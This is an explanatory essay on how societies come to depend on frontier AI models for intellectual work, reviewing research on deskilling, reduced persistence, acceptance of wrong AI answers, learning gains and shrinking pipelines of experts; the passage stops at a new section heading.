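# Depending on frontier AI models for intellectual work: how it arises, what it exposes and how to measure it

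## What it means for a society to depend on AI models for its thinking

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and other data and answers requests made in ordinary language. The most capable general-purpose models available at a given time are called *frontier models*, and a few companies run most of them. A company that runs a model and sells or grants access to it is a *provider*. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people have used these models for a growing share of their drafting, reading, calculating and arguing. A society depends on the models for its thinking to the extent that this work would go worse without them.

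An imagined team of eight officials in a transport ministry must advise on whether to charge drivers for entering a city centre. One official uses a frontier model to find and summarise the research on earlier schemes, and another uses it to draft the analysis. A colleague then uses it to check the draft for errors, and finally the team uses it to shorten forty pages to one for the minister. The team has used one company's product for every stage of the work, including the checking.

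All of this is use. It becomes *reliance* when the officials substitute the model's output for their own work, whether or not they could still do that work. Reliance is a form of *cognitive offloading*, which means handing a mental task to a tool or another person, as when someone writes a shopping list instead of memorizing it. Reliance is not bad in itself. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses "overreliance" only for cases where someone accepts a wrong output or delegates a decision they should have kept.

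*Dependence* is the degree to which a person or society would do worse if the models were withdrawn, given a stated time to adjust. The time allowed matters a great deal. If the service stops on Thursday afternoon, a team that owes a minister a paper on Friday is in trouble, even if its members could have written it themselves in a month. With a year's notice, the same team might hire two economists and hardly notice the loss. People can also rely heavily on a model without depending on it much. An official who has written a hundred such papers may let the model write the next one and, if it fails, need only an afternoon to write the paper without it.

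*Exposure* is the harm a dependent user can suffer through events or decisions outside the user's control. Suppose two ministries would do equally badly if every model vanished. One has a contract with a second provider as its *fallback* (the people, model or procedure that takes over when the usual model is unavailable). The other has built its templates and software around a single product, so it has a high *switching cost* (the time, money and quality lost in moving to another model or provider). An outage or a steep price rise at one company would be a serious problem for the second ministry but only a nuisance for the first.

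### How users reach a model

Much of this exposure comes from where the model is stored. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, set during training. For most frontier models, that file stays on the provider's computers. When the official types a request, the text travels to a data centre, where machines compute a reply and send it back. The provider can therefore replace the model with a newer one, change how it answers, restrict who may use it or switch it off, and the ministry has no say unless a contract forbids the change.

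Providers are also moving beyond systems that only take in and return text. OpenAI sells agents called dots, which monitor a user's connected email and calendar without prompting and, with permission, sign in to websites for the user, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A user who adopts them depends on the provider for more of the day's work, including tasks other than writing.

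An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters users can download and run on their own hardware. Once the ministry has downloaded the parameters, no provider can alter or withdraw that copy. Its team may depend on the model as much as before, but it has removed one large source of exposure. In exchange, it must buy machines, employ people who can run them, and accept the quality of the open model. Many users instead rent an open-weight model from a company that hosts it. They still rely on remote access, but if the host closes, another company can run the same model.

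A very large number of people now use models remotely. In late 2026, OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and more than 100 million paying users across consumer and business plans, according to Mediasat. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the company's earlier weekly figures: 100 million in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI also claims that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five Google handles, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company has not explained how it made the comparison.

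None of these figures measures dependence. Someone who asks for a recipe on Sundays and someone who can no longer draft a contract without help each count as one weekly user. The US Census Bureau's regular survey of whether firms use AI has the same limit. A firm that answers yes may have tried a model on one newsletter or rebuilt its whole back office around it. User totals do give some idea of reach. A bad decision at one AI company could affect more than a billion people within a week, even if it mattered little to most of them.

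### Why deferring to others is normal

People relied on other people's reasoning long before there were computers, and they probably could not have avoided it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defended the practice as rational. He observes that he believes many things, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, without having the evidence for them. Suppose that person A has evidence for some claim *p*, and person B has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. These reasons add nothing to the evidence for *p* itself, but Hardwig argues that they can still make B's belief in *p* rational, even when B could not do the inquiry, judge its merits or follow A's explanation.

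His argument for this is that if only first-hand evidence made a belief rational, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as its knowledge grew. A person who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with crude and untested opinions.

Experts, like everyone else, rely on evidence they don't hold themselves. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the groups that analysed it looked through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article came about. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without holding the evidence for it, or the knower in such cases is the community rather than any single member.

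So the ministry's team can't be faulted merely for accepting conclusions it cannot verify. But Hardwig attaches conditions to this defence, and it is less clear that a model meets them. A chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. Suppose the team uses a model to estimate the effect of a charge, and the answer is that traffic would fall by a fifth. If the figure comes from a study, the chain runs through the model to the researchers. If the model produced the figure itself, perhaps nobody has done the inquiry, and the team needs some other ground for trust. The obvious candidate is a track record of correct answers to similar questions that people could check. That is a respectable ground, and people trust thermometers on much the same basis, but it requires people who can check the answers and who keep doing so.

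Hardwig's layman can also check one expert by asking others, and may refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or acting in bad faith. Both are harder with frontier models. A patient who doubts one doctor can find a second who trained elsewhere, but someone who doubts one model has only a handful of others to try. Models built from similar material may also make *correlated errors*, errors that different models, or different users of one model, make on the same questions more often than chance would produce. To the extent that they do, a second opinion is less useful than it seems. It is also hard to find out what interests lie behind an answer, because only the provider knows how it shaped the model. And because the provider controls the model remotely, it can change the advice for every user at once and without notice, whereas human advisers change their minds at different times.

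Users also have limited insight into how a model reaches its answers. Laypeople already rely on experts without knowing their reasons, as Hardwig's argument assumes, but with a model there may be no one who knows the reasons. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) points out that even developers cannot fully explain how a chatbot arrives at its output. It contrasts chatbots with older software: a spreadsheet displays its assumptions in its formulas, and a search engine returns sources that the user has to compare, while a chatbot gives one finished answer. This slightly overstates the difference, because users can ask a chatbot for sources, and a competent reader can check a proof or a piece of code whatever its origin. The problem remains for forecasts and for judgments about how to weigh mixed evidence, which can't be checked this way, and policy papers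 consist largely of these.

Dependence on general-purpose models also means that one failure can affect many kinds of work. AI used to sit mostly in specialised systems, and Ghosh and colleagues give the examples of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and FourCastNet, which forecasts weather. A fault in FourCastNet disrupts the work of forecasters, but a fault in a general-purpose model can disrupt lawyers, nurses and the transport ministry at the same time, along with the neighbouring department that might otherwise have helped.

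### Two older worries

Forty years ago, factories already needed people who could still check the machine. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied plants in which computers ran an industrial process and human operators stood by. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. A takeover usually means that something unusual has happened, so the operator needs more skill than normal, but has been out of practice for months. Manual control loses its fine timing without practice, and rarely used knowledge is slow to come back. This loss of an existing skill through lack of practice is called *deskilling*. It shows in *unaided performance*, which here means how well a person does a task with no AI available.

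Newcomers are worse off than experienced workers because they never had the skill. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them manually, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. People cannot keep up effective visual attention for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens, and an operator who has to keep a log can write down the numbers without noticing what they are. The operator must also judge whether the computer is making certain decisions well, even though the plant installed it because it makes them better than the operator does. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

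The official who signs off the model's forty pages has this kind of job, but with some differences. Recovering from an error is easier because officials can look things up and have days to respond, while plant operators may have seconds. Errors are probably harder to detect, though. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and a wrong assumption in a well-written paragraph is not obvious. Her paper cannot settle how far skills in writing and analysis fade in the way manual control skills do, which is a question for experiments.

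The other worry is about relying on answers that work without anyone knowing why. Zittrain (2019), in *Intellectual Debt*, uses the title phrase for what people take on when they accept a machine's answers without independently looking for the theory behind them. The idea extends "technical debt", a programmers' term for shortcuts in code that save time now but take up time later. For example, chemists discovered aspirin in 1897 and an explanation of how it works followed in 1995, so patients benefited from it for about a century without one. Zittrain thinks intellectual debt is often worth taking on, and that it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving medicine because no one knows how it works.

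He has three concerns about what happens as this debt accumulates. First, without a theory it is hard to predict how a system will handle an unusual case. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no change, and Google's image recogniser identified it as guacamole. Second, systems can interact badly. Two booksellers on Amazon apparently set their prices by formula, one at 99.83% of its rival's price and the other at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each round raised the prices by about 27%, until an unremarkable used book about flies cost over $1.7 million. Third, science may suffer, because companies that hold the data and the tools may be content with answers and leave the theory unexplored.

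Zittrain was writing about systems that sorted images or predicted outcomes and generally could not explain their outputs. Today's models will give a reason for almost anything on request. That reason may not be what produced the answer, but a reader can test it, and doing so can reduce the debt.

*Intellectual Debt After Generative AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) argues that intellectual debt has become ordinary. To take it on, an institution once had to acquire a system, fit it into its work and decide what to ask it. Now anyone with an essay or a report to write can take it on without deciding to. O'Sullivan asks what happens to a culture when such documents no longer imply that their authors understood them. The Journal's *AI can spare us the frustration of thinking* gives a third-hand example. A chief operating officer read a colleague's long report carefully, sent detailed comments and asked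 what the colleague thought of it, but the colleague had generated it with AI and had no thoughts about it.

This debt differs somewhat from Zittrain's. Nobody knew how aspirin worked, whereas many people may understand the subject of the colleague's report even though the person who sent it does not. A society can fill that gap by asking someone who knows, as long as enough such people remain. People disagree about whether the habit also weakens individual minds, as the term "cognitive debt" implies. Downes (2026), who writes on learning and technology, agrees with the essayist Carlo Iacono that the evidence does not support this claim.

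### Calculators and satellite navigation

People have given up skills to machines before, usually without regret. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that losing speed at mental arithmetic is a fairly small worry because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors seldom do much harm. Language models affect reasoning, writing and judgment together, and are not yet consistently reliable across all three. The concern about reliability will weaken as models improve, but the concern about the breadth of skills affected will remain.

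A calculator also works without a connection to anyone, which makes it more like an open-weight model than like ChatGPT. Satellite navigation is closer to ChatGPT in this respect, because drivers rely on satellites that a government runs and could in principle switch off. So remote control over a useful mental aid is not new, and most people have accepted it calmly. But drivers notice when navigation is wrong because they fail to arrive, and they can fall back on road signs. The effects of bad AI advice on a congestion charge might take years to show, and by then they would be mixed with the effects of other causes.

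The comparison with calculators also fails because a model's analysis is harder to check once people lose the skill it replaces. Someone who has forgotten long division can still test a calculator on sums with known answers. But officials who stop analysing policy lose some of the ability they need to judge whether the model's analysis is any good.

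## What happens to people's skills when a model does the hard part

Experimenters have begun to test whether people who hand an analysis to a model lose the ability to do it themselves. Their results are easy to confuse because writers use "deskilling" for several different things. In the transport ministry, an experienced official may get worse at estimating traffic, which is deskilling in the strict sense. A recruit who has always had the model may never learn to do it. Either might be able to make the estimate but give up after five minutes when the model is down. Either might also accept a wrong estimate from the model, which can happen on the first day of using it and requires no change in skill.

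To show that people lost a skill, a researcher has to measure it before and after they used AI. To show that people failed to learn a skill, the researcher has to compare learners with and without AI. The researcher can detect people giving up sooner from the problems they skip, but can detect them accepting errors only by knowing when the model is wrong. Most of the studies below measure one of these effects well and the others badly or not at all.

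### Losing a skill

The main evidence of skill loss among experienced professionals comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can analyse the video and flag anything suspicious. This software is a specialised image recogniser, not a frontier model, but the doctor's position resembles the official's because a machine has taken over part of the looking. Hospitals track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

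Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied how the adenoma detection rate changed when doctors who had got used to AI software worked without it. They compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news outlet, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for that fall. It also reports an odds ratio of 0.69 after adjusting for patients' age and sex, meaning the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after the software was introduced.

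A fall of that size would matter a great deal to patients if the software caused it. But nobody assigned doctors at random to get used to the software or not, and the study had no comparison centres that went without it throughout. Anything else that changed that winter, such as the mix of patients or the number of examinations per day, could have contributed. When doctors used the software in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was higher than their rate without it in that period but lower than their rate without it in the earlier one. The doctors may have deteriorated and the software made up half the loss, or the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas.

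It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill or only the habit of looking carefully. A doctor who expects a box to appear around every growth may scan the screen less carefully, and might recover within a week of being told that no boxes will appear. Budzyń and colleagues describe an effect on "endoscopist behaviour", which could mean either.

Other colonoscopy data suggest the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, treats that study as a reassuring sign that doctors who work with detection software for a long time learn from it. Two groups of specialists looking at much the same kind of software have therefore reached opposite conclusions about the same skill, which is a reason to doubt that the Polish figures settle the question.

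The study of skill loss best known to the public offers weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and had trouble quoting from essays they had just finished. Only 18 people returned for the session relevant to lasting effects, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues criticise the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of transparency about procedure. Even if the recordings are sound, less brain activity during a task does not mean less ability to do it, since an expert's brain may also work less hard than a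 beginner's.

### Never learning it in the first place

The evidence on learning is better, because researchers can randomly assign learners to use AI and then test everybody. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind in ordinary mathematics lessons at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with only their textbook and notes. Others used "GPT Base", a plain chat interface to GPT-4, then OpenAI's frontier model. A third group used "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model but was instructed to give hints rather than the answer. All the students then took an exam without help.

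During practice, students using GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor students scored about the same. These figures are percentages of the textbook group's score, not percentage points.

GPT Tutor largely removed the harm seen with GPT Base, which shows that how a model answers matters, not just whether students have one. But students who used GPT Tutor did far better during practice and almost no better in the exam. A school that judged it by practice results alone would have thought it a great success. The exam came straight after the practice, at a single school, and the model made more mistakes in school mathematics than current ones do, so some of the harm from GPT Base may have come from bad explanations.

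*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar test on working adults. The study recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Afterwards, they all took a quiz without AI, which covered the ideas behind Trio, reading code that used it and finding errors in that code.

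The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin report as 17% (4.15 is about 15% of 27). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. They think this is because people without AI hit more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. This result is awkward for anyone who hopes that humans will check the model's code, because checking code requires finding errors.

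The AI group was not reliably faster, either. Some members spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. The speed result is less certain than the quiz result because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster and learned even less relative to the group without AI.

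More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, and people at every level of experience scored higher on average without AI. So experienced programmers can fail to learn too. They often encounter new tools, and can use AI instead of learning each one.

Results varied with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. Four people who had the assistant write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two people had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they scored 86%, but a group of two is too small to support a conclusion.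 The programmers also chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway.

Shen and Tamkin also mention earlier experiments in which using AI had no lasting effect on people's skills. Wiles and colleagues gave non-technical consultants AI help with data science and compared it to an exoskeleton, because the consultants could do technical work with it but not after it was removed. This isn't deskilling, since the consultants had never been data scientists. But a firm that reorganised itself around their new abilities would depend more on AI than before.

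### Giving up sooner

People may also stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In each experiment, some participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others worked without it. GPT-5 had been given each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone worked on the same three final problems without it. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers used skips to measure persistence.

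In the first experiment, people did arithmetic with fractions. On the final problems, those who had used AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, and almost anyone could solve three with AI. This rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the unaided group but only six of the 191 in the AI group. Because it removed the weakest people mainly from the unaided group, it would make AI look harmful even if AI had no effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and designed the next experiment to avoid it.

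That experiment, with 667 people, tested everyone on three easy fractions before anyone could use the AI, and used the results to decide whom to exclude. It also gave the unaided group a sidebar with solutions they had already seen, so that both groups lost something at the end. The gap shrank a lot, with the AI group solving 71% of the final problems and the unaided group 77%, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The AI group skipped 10% against 7%, which could easily be chance. The last experiment gave 201 people reading comprehension questions and found larger gaps. The AI group solved 76% against 89%, and skipped 8% against 1%.

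| Liu and colleagues' experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, flawed exclusion rule | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

At least part of the gap in scores comes from practice that the AI group missed. The unaided group had just done eleven or twelve practice problems and seen the solutions to those they got wrong, and people get better at fractions with practice. The lower scores are not evidence that anyone lost a skill, since adults don't forget within fifteen minutes how to subtract fractions. The skips are a more novel finding but a less certain one, because the best-designed fraction experiment did not clearly reproduce them.

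It is also unclear why participants skipped problems, because they received the same payment however they did and were told that wrong answers carried no penalty. After watching a machine solve eleven fractions, someone may reasonably see no point in doing the twelfth by hand for no extra money. It would be more worrying if students skipped problems that counted towards a grade, or if officials skipped problems in their jobs, but nobody has yet tested this.

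In the experiment with the pretest, Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly got answers from it solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% among people who never had AI. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern among programmers. But people who had the AI and ignored it solved 89%, far more than the unaided group, though neither group had any help. Most likely, the 37 people who ignored the AI were better at fractions to begin with, and the three easy pretest questions could not detect this. If so, self-selection probably also explains some of the difference between people who took hints and people who took answers.

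Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up. A model that finishes a task in seconds may change how long people think it should take, so that ordinary effort feels like a waste. And people who never struggle with a problem may never find out that they could have solved it. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments did not test either.

### Accepting wrong answers

People can follow bad advice without losing any skill, and this seems to be the easiest effect to produce in a laboratory. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They gave people puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more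 than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot if they wished. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed it to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a confident explanation either way.

In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71.0% right when it gave correct answers and 31.5% when it gave wrong ones. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and followed it about 80% of the time when they consulted it and it was wrong. They were also about 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale than people without a chatbot, even though roughly half of the advice was bad.

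The 80% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. More than half of the answers from people with no chatbot were wrong, and the chatbot gave the same wrong answer that people tend to give, so many of those who "followed" it would have made the mistake without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage. It is also hard to tell from an answer whether a person thought about it. Shaw and Nave count anyone who follows a wrong answer as surrendering, but a person may check the chatbot's explanation, find it convincing and still be wrong.

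It is also reasonable to trust something that is usually right. Averaged across the two conditions, people with a sabotaged chatbot got about 51% of the puzzles right, which is more than people without one. If users behaved the same way however reliable the chatbot was, it would raise their average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Real models are right far more often than that on puzzles of this kind. But the harm comes entirely from the cases where the model is wrong, and some of those matter much more than others. One disastrous estimate that an official passes on can outweigh forty small ones that were right.

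In an experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave also tried to make some of them more careful by giving them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and telling them immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for everyone else, which suggests that acceptance of wrong answers depends a good deal on whether people have a reason to check. However, they still did worse with wrong advice than with none. They got only 45.5% right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on the one puzzle they did without it.

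People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed thinking were less likely to. A 30-second deadline generally lowered scores, but when the chatbot's answers were correct, people who used it a lot still got 71% right.

These experiments did not measure skill over time, and they used puzzles that most people never meet at work. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, came closer to ordinary work by surveying 319 knowledge workers who used AI at least once a week. Workers reported thinking less critically when they had more confidence in the AI, and more critically when they had more confidence in themselves. That fits what Shaw and Nave found about trust. But the survey relied on people's descriptions of their own thinking and did not test whether they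 were accurate. Reports of little critical thinking may also be no cause for concern if the question was easy and the AI's answer was good. The survey also can't show whether AI makes people careless, because careless people may be more drawn to AI in the first place.

### When AI makes people better

Many experiments find that people learn more with AI, and they are no less careful than the ones that find harm. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) compared three groups of learners, 274 people in all, across four areas of mathematics. One group got worked solutions written by ChatGPT, one got help written by human tutors and one got no help. Learners with ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, and those with no help improved by 1.85%. The difference between ChatGPT's help and the tutors' was not statistically significant. So a model can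 explain mathematics well enough for people to learn from it, and if they don't learn, something other than the explanation must be the cause.

An experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke suggests that schools should not ration the model to make students try first and ask later. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, on 190researchblog, describes how 334 university students prepared for an economics exam that paid them for good results. Some students had only textbook material. Others also had an AI tutor built on GPT-4, either throughout or only after a period of reading on their own. Access to the tutor improved exam results without displacing reading, and the students who had it throughout did best.

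This seems to conflict with the result from the Turkish school, where open access did harm. The students' reasons for studying may explain part of the difference. Fischer, Rau and Rilke's students knew that money depended on their exam performance, so they had good reason to use the tutor to understand the material. Liu and colleagues' participants did not know that they would soon lose access to the AI, and they had nothing to gain from learning fractions. University students may also be better than fifteen-year-olds at judging what they have understood. These explanations are guesses, because no experiment has varied these factors while holding the model and the subject constant.

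Other designs build the restraint into the software. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025) had GPT-4 lead interactive homework sessions for high-school students learning English, with feedback and follow-up questions, and found gains in engagement and learning. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) reports on AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students in which the AI is forbidden to supply answers. The students got better support in planning and monitoring their own study, but the researchers want longer follow-up to see whether this lasts.

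A model can also help the teacher while students still do the practice themselves. Tutor CoPilot suggests what human tutors might say next during a lesson. In a two-month trial, 66% of students whose tutors had access to it passed their lesson tests, compared with 62% of other students, according to *LLM Support for Tutors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Students of the weakest tutors gained the most. The tool had no significant effect on end-of-year exams, perhaps because the trial was too short.

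The best evidence of improvement among experts comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and strong programs soon became available to anyone. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a Go program to judge how each move changed the player's chance of winning. The quality of play rose after the strong programs appeared. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these tended to be good, so the players were doing more than copying openings from a database.

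Using a program to rate Go players may favour those who have learned to play like one, but this is a fairly minor problem because programs beat every human, which is good reason to trust their judgement of moves. A bigger problem is that Go differs from most jobs in ways that favour learning. Professionals study with the program but compete without it, so they get constant practice at unaided play, and they find out within hours whether they were right. A transport official may use the model every day and never have to work without it. The Go result therefore shows that strong AI need not make experts worse, but it is a poor guide to what happens to such an official.

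### How far the short-term results stretch

The randomised trials provide fairly good evidence that when a model supplies answers people would otherwise have had to work out, they tend to do worse immediately afterwards than people who worked them out. This holds for schoolchildren, programmers and adults doing fractions, with three generations of OpenAI's models. The evidence that people also give up sooner is weaker, and the evidence that experienced people lose existing skills is weaker still. These findings don't apply to people who use a model for explanations, who sometimes learn more than they would have alone.

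Most of these studies stopped within the hour, so they can't show whether a decline lasts. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect survives until the following day. They cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT in their coursework later retained less of the material. In an essay-writing experiment, however, students who had produced better-rated essays with AI kept some of the changes in their writing when they wrote without it a week later. These few delayed tests disagree, so they can't establish a trend in either direction.

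Small gaps could also add up in different ways. Suppose the ministry's recruit learns a little less from each paper because the model drafts it. If every paper builds on the one before, he could be far behind after three years. But if he mostly misses the same few lessons, he might make them up in a month once he needs them. He might also handle three times as many papers and learn things his predecessors never had time for. An experiment with twelve fractions can't show which of these would happen. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which pools the results of many studies, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use. This doesn't support the idea that harm builds up over time, but it is only weak evidence against it, because a difference could have gone undetected and the studies covered courses rather than careers.

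The effect on a whole population also depends on how often people use models in place of practice, and some longer-run evidence exists on this. Records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, cover ten years and 3.2 million learning interactions. After ChatGPT appeared, college students spent less and less time on word problems, which can be pasted into a chatbot, relative to problems with interactive graphs, which are harder to paste. The difference reached about 27% after eleven quarters. High-school students showed a slightly larger drop and ten-year-olds showed none. Among the college students, the difference disappeared under supervision, so they probably had not just become quicker at word problems. Many students therefore appear to be skipping practice, which is the condition under which Bastani and colleagues found harm. But spending less time on homework does not necessarily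 make students less able, and some of the skipped practice may have been useless.

A longer trial would settle more, but such trials are getting harder to run. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin had to switch recruitment platforms and check screen recordings to get a group that would go without AI for an hour. A study of lasting skill decline would need people willing to go without it for years, and anyone who agrees to that is probably unusual.

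## How a profession or a society runs short of experts

The transport ministry could run out of people who can analyse traffic if it stopped producing new ones, even if none of its present officials lost any skill.

In many offices, beginners become experts by first doing the routine work. A junior analyst in a ministry cleans traffic counts and drafts simple tables, and a senior colleague corrects them. A frontier model can do much of this cheaply, so a ministry that uses one needs fewer juniors and gives those it hires less practice. This causes no problems for some years, because the senior analysts still know their job. As they retire, fewer people are ready to replace them, yet there are more drafts to check because the model produces more than the juniors did. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a research review by a team at Google,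 that supervising AI takes the same expertise that using it may weaken.

### Why a sensible employer stops training

Suppose a junior costs a transport consultancy £100,000 over two years in pay and supervision, and does routine work worth £70,000. Training her therefore costs the firm £30,000. Once trained, she will bring £80,000 in profit to whichever firm employs her, but she has an even chance of leaving for a competitor. The consultancy can expect £40,000 back, so it trains her.

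Then a model becomes able to do the same routine work for £40,000. The junior's work is now worth only that much to the firm, and training her costs £60,000. The firm can expect only £40,000 back from training her, so it stops hiring juniors. But the firms would gain £80,000 between them from her training, so they all lose if they all stop. No firm can fix the problem alone, because half the benefit of the training it pays for would go to its competitors.

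Economists' standard answer to this is that juniors should accept lower pay while they learn, because training also raises their own pay later. In this example, a pay cut of a little over £20,000 would be enough. But a graduate with rent to pay may not be able to afford that cut. Neither she nor the firm has any reason to consider the benefit to a ministry that later needs someone to check a model's figures.

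### A shortage that arrives late

Imagine a profession of 1,000 experts. Each year 5% of them retire and 50 newcomers qualify, so the number holds steady. Then the newcomers fall to 40 a year and stay there. If N is the number of experts:

N next year = 0.95 × N + 40

The number falls towards 800, where annual retirements (5% of 800, or 40) match arrivals. After t years it is 800 + 200 × 0.95^t. The profession loses ten people in the first year, which hardly anyone would notice, and after ten years it still has about 920.

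| Years after the fall | Experts if newcomers stay at 40 | Experts if newcomers return to 50 after year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 920 | 920 |
| 20 | 872 | 952 |
| 30 | 843 | 971 |
| Long run | 800 | 1,000 |

A real shortage could arrive even later. If it takes ten years to turn a recruit into an expert, a cut in hiring today has no effect on the number of experts until year 10, and the number reaches 920 only in year 20. If employers then go back to hiring as before, the number of experts keeps falling for another ten years, to about 872, because fewer recruits began training during the cut. If the amount of work to check grows by 5% a year while the number of experts falls to 920 over ten years, each expert ends up with about 77% more to check.

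The arithmetic leaves out anything that would correct the shortage. Scarce experts can charge more, which should persuade some to retire later and some students to join the profession. An expert with a good model may also do the work of two, so 800 could be enough.

### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

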